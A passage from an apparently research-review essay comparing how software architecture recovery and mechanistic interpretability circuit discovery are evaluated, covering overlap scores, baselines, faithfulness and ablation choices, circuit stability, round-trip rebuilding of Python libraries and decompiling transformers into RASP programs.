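The techniques did worst against the directories on Hadoop, where none scored above 41% and copying the directory names would have scored 63%. The directories also covered 28% of Hadoop's certified components at the 50% threshold, while the best technique covered 9%. For Bash, Chromium and ITK, the best technique scored within a few points of the directories in either direction.

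Part of this success may come from the directories' influence on the certified architectures. The directories also did less well on other scores. On a2a, Bash's directories scored 64%, while every technique that used symbol dependencies scored between 79% and 84%. Depending on the score, a researcher could truthfully report that recovery techniques clearly beat Bash's directories or that they don't beat them at all.

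Across all the systems and data types, ACDC was the only technique that consistently matched or beat k-means. Bunch was better on some scores and worse on others. LIMBO and WCA, which both repeatedly merge similar clusters, generally did worse. Lutellier and colleagues suggest that this kind of merging may be poorly suited to architectures with a single level of components. ACDC's result is more impressive because k-means was given a number of clusters close to the certified number, while ACDC had to find its own.

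K-means improved greatly when it was given data on the modules that developers had declared, reaching 78% on Chromium and 68% on ITK. The best specialised technique scored 79% and 64%. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to matter little once a method has the developers' own modules.

Some of the scores show that the techniques need much improvement. With file-level data, none of them matched even one of ITK's 11 components by more than half. A lower threshold can hide such failures. On Hadoop, LIMBO covered none of the components at the 50% or 33% thresholds, but with include dependencies it covered 64% of them at the 10% threshold.

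Earlier studies had also ranked the techniques inconsistently. In one, LIMBO did about as well as ACDC, and in another it did much worse. Lutellier and colleagues think this may be because the studies used different scores.

SARIF is more accurate than the older techniques, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with the folder structure itself. That comparison would have been especially useful because SARIF uses folders as one of its inputs. Without folder information, its average MoJoFM fell from 61% to 51% and its average ARI from 39% to 27%. It still beat the older techniques on average, so it isn't just copying the folders, but we can't tell from these results how much it improves on them.

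A program's directories may be close to the certified architecture of one version and still be a poor way to detect changes in the architecture between versions. Le and colleagues used packages as a "sanity check" when they studied such changes. They found that packages were especially misleading when programmers changed only the contents of existing packages, because some of those changes had far-reaching effects on the architecture, and ACDC and ARC picked these up.

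### When the recovery has the wrong number of components

SARIF did badly on only one of the nine systems, a data-management program called OODT. OODT's certified architecture divides 892 files into 216 components, or about four files each. With its default settings, SARIF produced 28 clusters.

No method could get a good score that way. At the 50% threshold, a recovered cluster can match at most one certified component. Even if all 28 clusters were perfect, they would cover only 13% of the 216 components.

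Zhang and colleagues then increased the setting that controls the level of detail by a factor of 20, and SARIF returned 180 clusters:

| Score on OODT | SARIF, 28 clusters | SARIF, 180 clusters | Best older technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoJoFM | 29% | 56% | 50% |
| a2a | 80% | 88% | 86% |
| ARI | 20% | 48% | 24% |

Both runs used the same dependencies, words and folders, but changing one number moved SARIF from well behind the best older technique to clearly ahead of it. The original result was therefore poor evidence that SARIF had failed to identify OODT's structure.

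The second result has its own problem, because Zhang and colleagues knew they were aiming for about 216 clusters, and a maintainer would not. They had chosen the default because they think 20 to 30 clusters are about right for someone who wants to understand a system quickly, and the low-scoring version might well be better for that reader.

A recovery can also lose points for differing from the known answer in a reasonable way. The developers' diagram of a camera program separates the "source" side from the "sink" side and shows data processing in each. Zhang and colleagues found that the two sides share 22 of the 26 data-processing files. SARIF grouped the data-processing files together, which lowered its score. Zhang and colleagues argue that this grouping describes the code better than the diagram does. They have a point, although they built SARIF and so have an interest in defending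 its result.

A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of clusters, or score each method at several levels of detail and report all the results. Circuit researchers already do something similar when they plot a circuit's faithfulness against its size. Architecture researchers could likewise plot ARI against the number of clusters.

### How much do two circuits overlap?

Circuit researchers often compare two circuits by counting the parts they share. The usual score is the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit:

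J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two lists of ten attention heads share eight, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share one, it is 1/19, or 0.05.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that this can go badly wrong. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logic proofs written in the proof-checking language Lean. Each model had eight layers and 1,024 attention heads. They extracted circuits from a dense model and from a sparse one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, then asked whether the two models used the same circuits.

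They compared the circuits by their connections and by their heads. They grouped the connections by layer, by the types of part at each end, and by whether those parts also appeared in the circuits for simpler proofs, then took the ten highest-scoring groups from each model. For the heads, they counted the connections that ran through each one and took the ten with the most.

| What they compared | Overlap | Overlap of random selections |
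|---|---|---|
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Heads, with ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.199 |
| Heads, with ties broken at random | 0.028 | |

The first row shows almost no overlap between the models beyond what chance would produce, while the second shows that they share about eight of their ten main heads. The probability of a random selection doing as well as the second result is below 0.001.

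The second result came almost entirely from how the program broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and among these the program always picked the ones that came first in its numbering. It therefore picked many of the same heads for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

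The significance test didn't catch this because its random selections skipped the faulty step. The test drew them independently for each model, from the heads that the program had already chosen. A baseline can expose a mistake in a method only if it includes the step where the mistake is.

Heads in the same layer also have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes, so there is no particular reason for models trained from different random weights to use heads with the same numbers. Yet when Sheng and Fu compared such models at 90% sparsity, with the same tie-breaking rule, the overlap between heads was 0.953. Such high overlap between two arbitrary numbering systems probably reflects the tie-breaking rule more than the models, though this is an inference from how transformers work.

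Software researchers don't have this problem when they compare two groupings of one program, because `rules` is the same file in both. They would have it if they compared two separately written programs by file number. Sheng and Fu's connection groups are less affected, because layers and types of part mean much the same thing in both models.

They also measured each head's importance directly, by replacing its output and recording how much worse the model became. On this measure, the overlap between the top ten heads of a dense and a sparse model averaged 0.00585 across the nine tasks, which is the average if the models shared one head on one task and none on the others. Two random sets of ten heads would have an average overlap of about 0.005.

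Although the original rule misrepresented how similar the two models were, it did find heads that mattered more than most. Sheng and Fu checked how many of the 90 heads it chose in each model were among the 100 with the largest measured effects. There were 31 in the dense model and 46 in the sparse one, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

### High overlap and high baselines

The choice of baseline also affected the result for connections. The figure of 0.155 comes from random selections that favour high-scoring groups, as the real method does. Random selections that treat all groups equally overlap by only 0.126. The observed overlap of 0.163 would be just statistically significant against this easier baseline (p = 0.04), but it is far from significant against the harder one (p = 0.32).

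The harder baseline seems the right one here, because some kinds of connection may score highly in almost any model of this design, and two models that share only those don't necessarily share an algorithm. But when Sheng and Fu compared the dense model with models at 25%, 50% and 90% sparsity, the overlap was above the same kind of baseline each time. At 50%, for example, the overlap was 0.326 and the baseline was 0.186. Their evidence therefore counts against one particular claim of similarity but doesn't rule out that models can share circuits.

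A raw overlap can also rise because there are fewer parts to choose from. Connection groups in the dense and sparse versions overlapped by about 0.14 in eight-layer models and about 0.40 in four-layer models. The random baseline also rose, from about 0.15 to 0.39, so there was little overlap beyond chance at either depth. The higher raw overlap therefore doesn't show that shallow models are more alike.

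Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from one model, and the two versions overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, random selections overlapped almost as much, by 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap is weak evidence that the extraction is stable. Similarly, LIMBO scored 80% on a2a for groupings that were no better than chance.

Sheng and Fu also compared the order in which the two extractions ranked the groups, giving more weight to the top of the list. That agreement was 0.86 to 0.88, while random orderings reached only about 0.4. In this case the extraction was repeatable, but the overlap between the top tens was a poor measure of repeatability.

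### Which baselines should circuit studies report?

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which circuit they are reporting, how they extracted and scored it, how they broke ties, and which random baseline they used. They also ask researchers to report any negative controls, which are tests on circuits that should fail.

Their own controls show why these are useful. They kept only the circuits for the simple steps that make up a compound proof and removed the rest of the model. In the dense model, these circuits preserved 92.6% of its correct predictions on the compound proof. Random circuits of the same size, with parts from the same layers, preserved 29.8%, but circuits for the wrong simple steps preserved 77.4%. Comparing only with random circuits would therefore make the extraction method look more successful than it was.

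So most of the advantage over random circuits didn't depend on having the right circuits. Sheng and Fu think the tasks may share parts that deal with their common format. Comparing only against random circuits would not have revealed this. Similarly, a random grouping of Hadoop's files would have been much easier to beat than its directories.

The software results suggest a few baselines that each guard against a different mistake. Except for the controls that Sheng and Fu used, these baselines are inferred from the two literatures.

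| Baseline | What a good score for it would mean |
|---|---|
| Random parts, matched for number, layer and type | The method adds little to a choice of layers and sizes |
| The circuit for a related but different task | The circuit mostly contains general machinery |
| The parts with the largest individual effects | A simple ranking is enough |
| The whole network | The score doesn't penalise an answer that explains nothing |
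| The same method on an untrained network | The result doesn't depend on anything the network learned |

The ranking by individual effects is the closest equivalent to k-means, because it is simple, standard and not designed to find an algorithm. The directories have no close equivalent, since a network's layers and heads have no declared roles. The circuit for a related task may be the best substitute because, like the directories, it is something a researcher might already have and a new method should beat.

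The untrained network is the most demanding item on the list. Sheng and Fu's random baselines all select parts or connections from trained models, so they can't show whether the whole procedure would find an equally convincing circuit in an untrained one. To test this, a researcher would give a network random weights, run the same discovery method with the same settings, and measure how well a small circuit reproduces the network's output. Running the comparison of heads on two untrained networks might also have exposed the tie-breaking mistake, because training couldn't explain any strong agreement between them.

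Daniel Filan and colleagues already used two versions of this control in their study of clusters in network weights: randomly initialised networks, and random networks with the same weight distribution as the trained ones.

Circuit researchers could use both versions. New random weights are easy to generate, but they differ from trained weights in many ways that have nothing to do with algorithms. Shuffling a trained network's weights within each layer keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. A small circuit found in the shuffled network wouldn't necessarily be false, because a few parts of a random network may really be responsible for most of its outputs. But it would mean that finding a small circuit in the trained network is not, by itself, evidence of a learned algorithm.

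## Testing a recovered circuit by intervention

Researchers can compute similarity scores only when they know the correct answer, which they don't for most trained networks. But they can still test a recovered circuit by keeping its units and connections, ablating everything else, and checking whether the network behaves as it did before.

Architecture recovery seldom uses a test like this. A recovered architecture assigns every file to a component, so no files are left outside it to switch off, and a program missing half its files usually won't compile. A network with half its connections overwritten still produces an output, although that output depends partly on the replacement values the researcher chose.

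### Measuring faithfulness

A common measure, which Makou, Niu and colleagues use in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the full model M and the circuit C:

KL = average over prompts x of Σ_y p_M(y|x) · ln( p_M(y|x) / p_C(y|x) )

Here p_M(y|x) is the probability that the full model assigns to the answer y, and p_C(y|x) is the probability after the ablation. A perfectly faithful circuit has a divergence of 0, and higher values indicate a less faithful circuit.

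Suppose the only possible answers are "Mary" and "John", and a researcher tests two circuits on two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary", prompt 1 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Probability of "Mary", prompt 2 | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| KL divergence, prompt 1 | | 0.116 | 0 |
| KL divergence, prompt 2 | | 0 | 0.020 |
| **Average KL divergence** | | **0.058** | **0.010** |
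| Prompts with the same top answer as the model | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

For circuit A on prompt 1, the sum is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116. Circuit B has the better average, but it picks the wrong name on prompt 2, where the model was nearly undecided. So a circuit can score better on even a simple faithfulness measure while matching fewer of the model's answers.

### Completeness and minimality

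A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), which described the indirect object circuit, gives the example of a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but the model uses both.

The paper therefore adds two criteria. Let F be the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and let K be any set of units in the circuit. Completeness requires

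|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

to be small for every K. In other words, the circuit and the full model should suffer equally when they lose the same parts. If K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left while the model still has C₂, so the test exposes the omission.

Minimality requires every unit v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each v, there should be some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

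is large. If the circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing a unit of C₁ may change nothing at first, but it breaks the behaviour once C₂ is gone. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a rougher version, in which researchers ablate random components of the circuit (2024) and see whether the behaviour changes.

The indirect object circuit did well on faithfulness. F was 3.56 for the full model and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, keeping 87% of the performance. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some changed F by only about 1% of its original value. The circuit did worse on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, produced small differences between circuit and model, but a search that chose heads one at a time to maximize the difference reached 3.09, almost the size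 of the original effect. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit did, but was easier to show incomplete.

Checking completeness fully would mean testing every subset of the circuit. With several ablated runs per subset, this is impractical, if not impossible, for 26 heads, and it is infeasible for circuits with hundreds of connections. A reported completeness score therefore depends on how thoroughly someone searched for subsets that fail the test.

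### How much the ablation matters

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices behind every faithfulness test. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate units or connections, what to replace their signals with, and at which token positions to intervene. They also choose whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

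The choices changed the results a lot. The original test of the indirect object circuit gave 87%, but other reasonable versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the gap between the right and wrong names' scores is larger in the circuit than in the model, and a score below 0% means the circuit scores the wrong name higher. Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. If the gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1 in the model, and 3 and 2 in the circuit, the averages are equal and the circuit scores 100%. But averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

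This problem remains even when the mechanism is planted. In the Tracr network that computes the fraction of letters that are "x", the attention head gets information about token positions directly from the input. That information is the same for every prompt, so replacing it with the signal from another prompt (resampling) changes nothing, while replacing it with zero removes it. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier comparison graded three discovery methods against the zero-ablation circuit although they searched by resampling, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for searching and grading, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

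The choice between keeping whole units and keeping individual connections can matter even more. If a circuit contains one connection from a head, a permissive test keeps all of that head's outgoing connections, including ones the discovery method rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a researcher claims that particular connections perform the computation, the right test is the stricter one, which keeps only the connections in the circuit.

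Scores also depend on the prompts. Miller and colleagues found higher scores when the name that should complete the sentence came second than when it came first. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on sentences where that name came first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences where it came second. So a circuit can do better on prompts it wasn't found on, perhaps because those prompts are easier for circuits.

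This sensitivity persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation that researchers found and tested by swapping in signals from other prompts. When they swapped in average signals instead, circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model scored 0.92. In response to such results, Seth and colleagues designed their library to report six diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score. Researchers can then see when the diagnostics disagree, but they still have to decide which one fits their claim.

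### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models, and ten InterpBench networks with known circuits. In one of the tasks, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

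They always compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit could do better just by keeping more of the model. They calculated each circuit's KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured its behaviour on 100 others. The behavioural measure, Q, was the share of answers that matched the full model's. For Greater-Than, Q was instead the share of years that were late enough. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the lower Q.

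In the first experiment, they made new circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the reference circuit with components from outside it. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling, 6.2% when the missing signals were replaced with averages, and 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros (zero ablation), which is slightly worse than chance. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

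Zero ablation could even rank a damaged circuit above the known one. For one InterpBench network, it did so in 129 of 180 comparisons, and the damaged circuits it ranked higher had a Q 61 points lower on average. This may be partly because the InterpBench networks learned in training to tolerate signals from other runs, but not zeros.

The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (circuits), and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the connections. Geng and colleagues ran each method up to 30 times per task and compared the distinct circuits it returned. The table shows how often ranking by faithfulness put a pair of circuits in the wrong order on the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in Q in brackets.

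| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC (circuits) | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The resampling column is the fairest test, and its losses are small. A loss of 1 or 2 points means one or two different answers in a hundred, so many of these pairs were nearly tied, and another set of test prompts might have reversed some of them. Others may be like circuits A and B above, where KL and the top answer disagree although nothing is wrong with the ablation. In the first experiment, resampling never ranked an edited circuit above the reference when the edited circuit was 5 or more points worse. When it compared two edited circuits on the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs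 had a loss that large.

The other two columns are harder to interpret because Q also relies on ablation. Geng and colleagues measured Q by resampling, so a faithfulness score based on zero ablation had to predict behaviour under a different intervention. Some of the disagreement probably arises because each ablation has its own correct circuit, as Miller and colleagues found in the Tracr network. The results for zero ablation are good evidence that the ablations disagree, but weaker evidence that resampling is right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a high Q doesn't show that a circuit is the real mechanism.

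They attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The units in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and the ablation replaces some of those signals. One circuit may perform better with the replaced signals without being a better account of the intact model.

To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and counted a success only if the same set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. This worked for 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 cases it was enough to restore about 5% of the places where ablated signals arrived, typically the inputs to a single component.

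Small parts of the surrounding context can therefore determine which circuit looks better. But 50 attempts give a ranking many chances to change, and a restored signal may carry part of the answer into a circuit that couldn't compute it. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would be a useful control. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as easily, the 96 successes would mostly show that the rankings are fragile.

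### Would another sample give the same circuit?

A faithfulness score describes one circuit, usually found from one set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat that circuit as an estimate, like a survey average, and ask how much it would vary.

In one study, researchers used the bootstrap to make 100 new datasets, drawing prompts at random from the original so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They then ran the discovery method on each dataset. On average, across three models and three tasks, 56% of the connections that appeared in either of two resulting circuits appeared in both. This overlap was about 80% when the researchers instead used new prompts of the same kind or paraphrased the old ones, though they tested paraphrases on only two of the tasks.

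Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates was often larger than their average. The discovery method then keeps or drops each connection, so a small change in a borderline score can change the circuit.

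The method's settings mattered even more. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants from the EAP family on Greater-Than in a small Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20% of prompts, so there was almost no reason to prefer one of them for its faithfulness. Yet their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. The results for indirect object identification were also unstable, but that isn't very surprising because those circuits were poor. They had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time.

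This doesn't necessarily contradict the high stability that Seth and colleagues reported for EAP-IG, because their library scores whole components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared individual connections. A method could reliably find the same heads but find different links between them each time.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. This overlap needs to be compared with a random baseline, because two circuits that each keep most of a network's connections will overlap a lot by chance.

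An unstable circuit can still work well. Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. In their largest model, circuits from the same kind of data overlapped by only 0.385. They also extracted separate circuits for rare and common words. Connections found in the circuits for only one frequency range helped on the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on their own range, so the differences between these circuits mostly weren't evidence of different mechanisms. Instability can come from several equally good circuits or from noisy estimates, and Méloux and colleagues stress that their results can't separate the two.

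### Dynamic analysis and mutation testing

Software engineers have methods that resemble these tests, though they mostly use them for purposes other than recovering an architecture. Dynamic analysis, which means studying a program by running it, misses any code that the run didn't use, just as a circuit found from one kind of prompt can miss parts that only other prompts use.

The closest match to circuit ablation is observation-based slicing. The tool deletes a few lines, runs the program's tests, and makes the deletion permanent if a chosen value stays the same. *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing* (Binkley and Moonen, 2022) studies a weakness of this method that interpretability researchers will recognize. The tool may delete the line `a = 0` when the memory reserved for `a` happens to contain zero already, so the deletion seems harmless only because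 of the value left in memory.

Binkley and Moonen sliced 69 C programs with three combinations of compiler and runtime, used separately and together. The choice of setup affected the slice in about a third of cases. For example, in a program that counts words, only one of the three setups kept the line that set a variable to zero.

Their remedy is to accept a deletion only if it works in several environments, which usually gives larger slices. Circuit researchers could likewise require a circuit to pass whether the removed signals are replaced with resampled values, averages or zeros, though this is an inference from the two literatures. One drawback is that the extra connections might only supply background information, such as token positions, that the researcher didn't want to explain. Another is that the rules of C determine that `a = 0` matters, whatever the memory contained, but no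 such rules determine which ablation of a network is correct.

Mutation testing evaluates a program's tests rather than the program itself. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing > with ≥, and runs the tests on each altered copy. If the tests still pass, either they are too weak to detect the change or the change doesn't affect the program's behavior.

Geng's first experiment does much the same for faithfulness, though this comparison is also an inference. The edited circuits correspond to the altered copies, and a good score should get worse when an edit does damage. Circuit researchers could routinely swap a few components of their circuit at random and report how often the score gets worse. An edit that has no effect would need the same care as in software, because a backup head may have taken over.

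### Intervention and the level of description

Intervention can find mistakes that similarity scores can't, including mistakes in the known answer, because a similarity score only measures how closely two descriptions agree. If removing a head breaks the behaviour, the head matters, even if every published circuit leaves it out. Architecture researchers could also test some of their claims this way. For example, if display relies on analysis but not the reverse, replacing `chart` with a dummy version should leave the totals unchanged.

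But keeping a circuit and ablating the rest doesn't test a researcher's description of the circuit. The same 26 heads would get the same faithfulness score whether the researcher sorted them into seven groups, three groups or none. The test also leaves open which units to include. Sheng and Fu extracted a compact circuit of attention outputs and MLP neurons, a wider graph that also included the parts that read, write and route information, and a third graph pruned to a fixed limit on lost performance. All three are meant to preserve the behaviour, so checking that they do can't determine which one to report.

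Interchange interventions go further because they test what a part of the network stores. But they can only reject a description, and two descriptions at different levels may both pass. For the network that adds three numbers, "it adds the inputs" and "it adds the first two, then the third" can both be true. The first is enough to predict the network's output, but anyone who plans to edit the unit that stores the intermediate sum needs the second.

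## Rebuilding the system from its recovered description

Ablation can show that a part of a system matters, but not whether a description of the system omits anything important. A round-trip test checks this more directly. Someone recovers a description of the system, a builder makes a copy from it, and researchers compare the copy with the original.

Suppose a programmer who has never seen the household program receives only the engineer's account of its three components and writes a new version. If the new version sorts the same payments into the same categories, the account and the programmer's general knowledge were together enough to reproduce that behaviour.

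The test uses the original system as its reference, so people don't have to supply one or decide which of several reasonable architectures is right. Certifying an architecture takes a lot of expert work, but a round trip needs only a program and its tests.

However, the builder can use prior knowledge to fill gaps in the description, so the researchers need to know how well the same builder does without the description. They also need to limit what counts as a description, since a complete copy of the source code would pass the test.

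### Rebuilding 29 Python libraries

In October 2026 Sas and colleagues reported a round-trip test on 29 small Python libraries. A language model read each library's dependency graph, README and build files, but not the rest of its code. It then wrote a statement of what the library's users want (the intent), a list of requirements and an architecture document.

A coding agent rebuilt each library from scratch. It always received the intent, 30% of the library's tests, and a "contract" naming the modules, classes and functions that the tests import. In half of the runs it also received the requirements and architecture. The other 70% of the tests stayed hidden until grading.

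The agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests when given only the intent, and 35.8% when also given the requirements and architecture. This difference is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.6 to +5.8 percentage points). The effect on individual libraries ranged from a loss of 21.9 points to a gain of 24.3, but repeated runs under identical conditions also varied a lot.

The agent may have run out of steps. It used its full budget of 1,000 steps in 69% of runs and passed only about half of the tests it could see. An agent with a larger budget might make more use of the documents, or might need them even less.

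The documents did change how the agent divided up the code. Sas and colleagues measured this with module F1, which ignores the modules named in the contract. Precision P is the share of the agent's remaining modules that the original also has, recall R is the share of the original's remaining modules that the agent created, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the contract for the household program lists `page` and `totals`, and the agent adds `chart`, `rules` and a single file called `readers`. Apart from the files in the contract, the original has `chart`, `rules`, `read_csv` and `read_pdf`. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57, although the new program might pass every test.

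Adding the requirements and architecture raised average module F1 from 0.54 to 0.63 across 24 libraries. The average excludes the other five libraries because their contracts named every module. F1 rose in 17 of the 24, mostly because the agent created more of the original modules.

Part of this gain could come from copying names. The documents name some of the original modules, and module F1 gives no credit for an equivalent module with a different name. A second score ignores module names and uses the Adjusted Rand Index to check whether the two versions group the same functions and classes together. It went from 0.92 to 0.88, which is not a significant change, though a score that starts at 0.92 has little room to improve. Sas and colleagues reply that documents naming more of the modules didn't produce larger gains, which is some evidence that the agent used the design and not just the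 names. But the results are clearer about which modules exist than about how the agent grouped the code.

A smaller concern is that the agent may have seen these public libraries during training. Anything it memorized was available in both conditions, so memorization probably doesn't explain the difference.

The study shows that matching behaviour and matching structure are separate results. Judged by test scores alone, the architecture documents would have seemed to make no difference. Conversely, a copy of the household program could have the same six files but add up the totals wrongly. A maintainer who wants to know where to make a change needs the structure to match, but someone who only wants a working replacement can ignore it.

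Round-trip results can also differ from ratings of a document's quality. Two language models each wrote a set of documents, and on a larger sample of projects an automated judge rated one model 3.48 out of 5 and the other 3.02. The lower-rated model's documents raised module F1 by 0.12, compared with 0.08 for the higher-rated model's. That difference isn't significant, but the results give no evidence that the higher-rated model's documents were more useful to a builder.

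### Decompiling a transformer into a program

Researchers who rebuild a neural network usually produce a program instead of another network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) decompiles small transformers, trained in the ordinary way, into RASP programs. This is the reverse of Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into weights.

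Their version of the language, D-RASP, starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. It has four main operations:

- `select` scores how strongly one position should attend to another.
- `aggregate` turns those scores into weights and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
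- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

The method begins with a simplifying assumption about layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations before each block. Huang and colleagues replace

γ · (x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β

with

γ′ · (x − x̄) + β

where x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations x, and γ, β and ε are fixed numbers. In the original formula, the divisor depends on all the activations at once, so nobody can separate the contribution of one head from the rest. With a constant γ′, each contribution passes through the step independently, and the residual stream becomes a sum with one term for every path through the network.

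The method then gives each path its own variable. If the assumption holds exactly, the resulting program computes the same thing as the network, but it can be enormous. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer adds four variables for every existing one, and the MLP step then doubles the total. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. The `select` operations compare variables in pairs, so the number of these operations grows roughly a hundredfold per layer. A one-layer model gives a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model gives one of 16,201,616 lines.

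The simplification step makes the program readable:

1. A training procedure learns which connections it can replace with constants. It balances the number of connections it keeps against the KL divergence from the original model's outputs, and it learns the γ′ values at the same time. It removes whole groups of paths first, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.
2. The method tries to split each MLP into functions of one variable, and to replace each function with a standard one from a library.
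3. It does the same for the matrices in `select` and `project`. For example, the identity matrix means "attend to positions with the same token". If no standard matrix works, it looks for one with few nonzero entries and whole numbers.

Both programs above came from models that find the most frequent symbol in a string, and pruning reduced both to the same three lines. The program averages the tokens it has processed, uses the averages as scores for the possible answers, and turns those scores into a prediction. For the string "abac", the scores are 0.5 for a and 0.25 each for b and c, so the answer is a.

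Another program copies a list with no repeated numbers. It records which token came before each position, finds the position that followed the current token in the original list, and copies the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, the program copies the 6. This mechanism is an induction head, and the method recovered it automatically.

### When decompilation succeeds

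Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the resulting program matched the model's answers at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. The tasks included algorithms and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For a formal language, the model had to output which symbols could come next.

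| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 11 | 17 |
| Best model worked on longer inputs | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, decompiled | 8 | 9 |
| Best model failed on longer inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, decompiled | 0 | 0 |

The successes include sorting, counting from one number to another, and copying a list backwards. The failures include adding binary numbers, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of ones (parity).

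Huang and colleagues think decompilation fails on models that can't handle longer inputs because those models probably don't contain a short program. This is plausible, but the test also required the program to reproduce the models' erratic answers on long inputs. The researchers checked six models that did almost perfectly on short inputs and poorly on the longest ones. Three could be decompiled when the program had to match their answers only on short inputs. The other three still couldn't, so they apparently produced correct answers in a way that the method can't simplify.

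The five formal languages that failed despite good models are harder to explain this way. The method decompiled models that recognise correctly nested brackets up to depths of 2, 4 and 12, but not the model for depth 3, which worked perfectly on long inputs. Depth 3 should be no harder than depth 4. The depth-3 model relied on the full layer normalisation, so the method failed because this particular network did not satisfy its main assumption, not because the task was too difficult.

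One clear advantage of programs over circuits is that they don't depend on where in the network a computation happens. Huang and colleagues trained ten models from different random weights to find the most frequent symbol. Pruning left seven different graphs, but all ten models gave the same program. Comparing programs would therefore avoid the arbitrary head numbers that distorted Sheng and Fu's comparison of circuits.

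In the final programs, library operations replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP functions. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps and sample inputs.

### Extracting code from networks chosen to be simple

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier approach, MIPS, which looks for recurrent networks whose internal states are already nearly discrete and extracts Python programs from them. It searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, simplifies the weights, and groups the hidden states into clusters. If the clusters can stand for bits or whole numbers, MIPS tabulates how each state leads to the next and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

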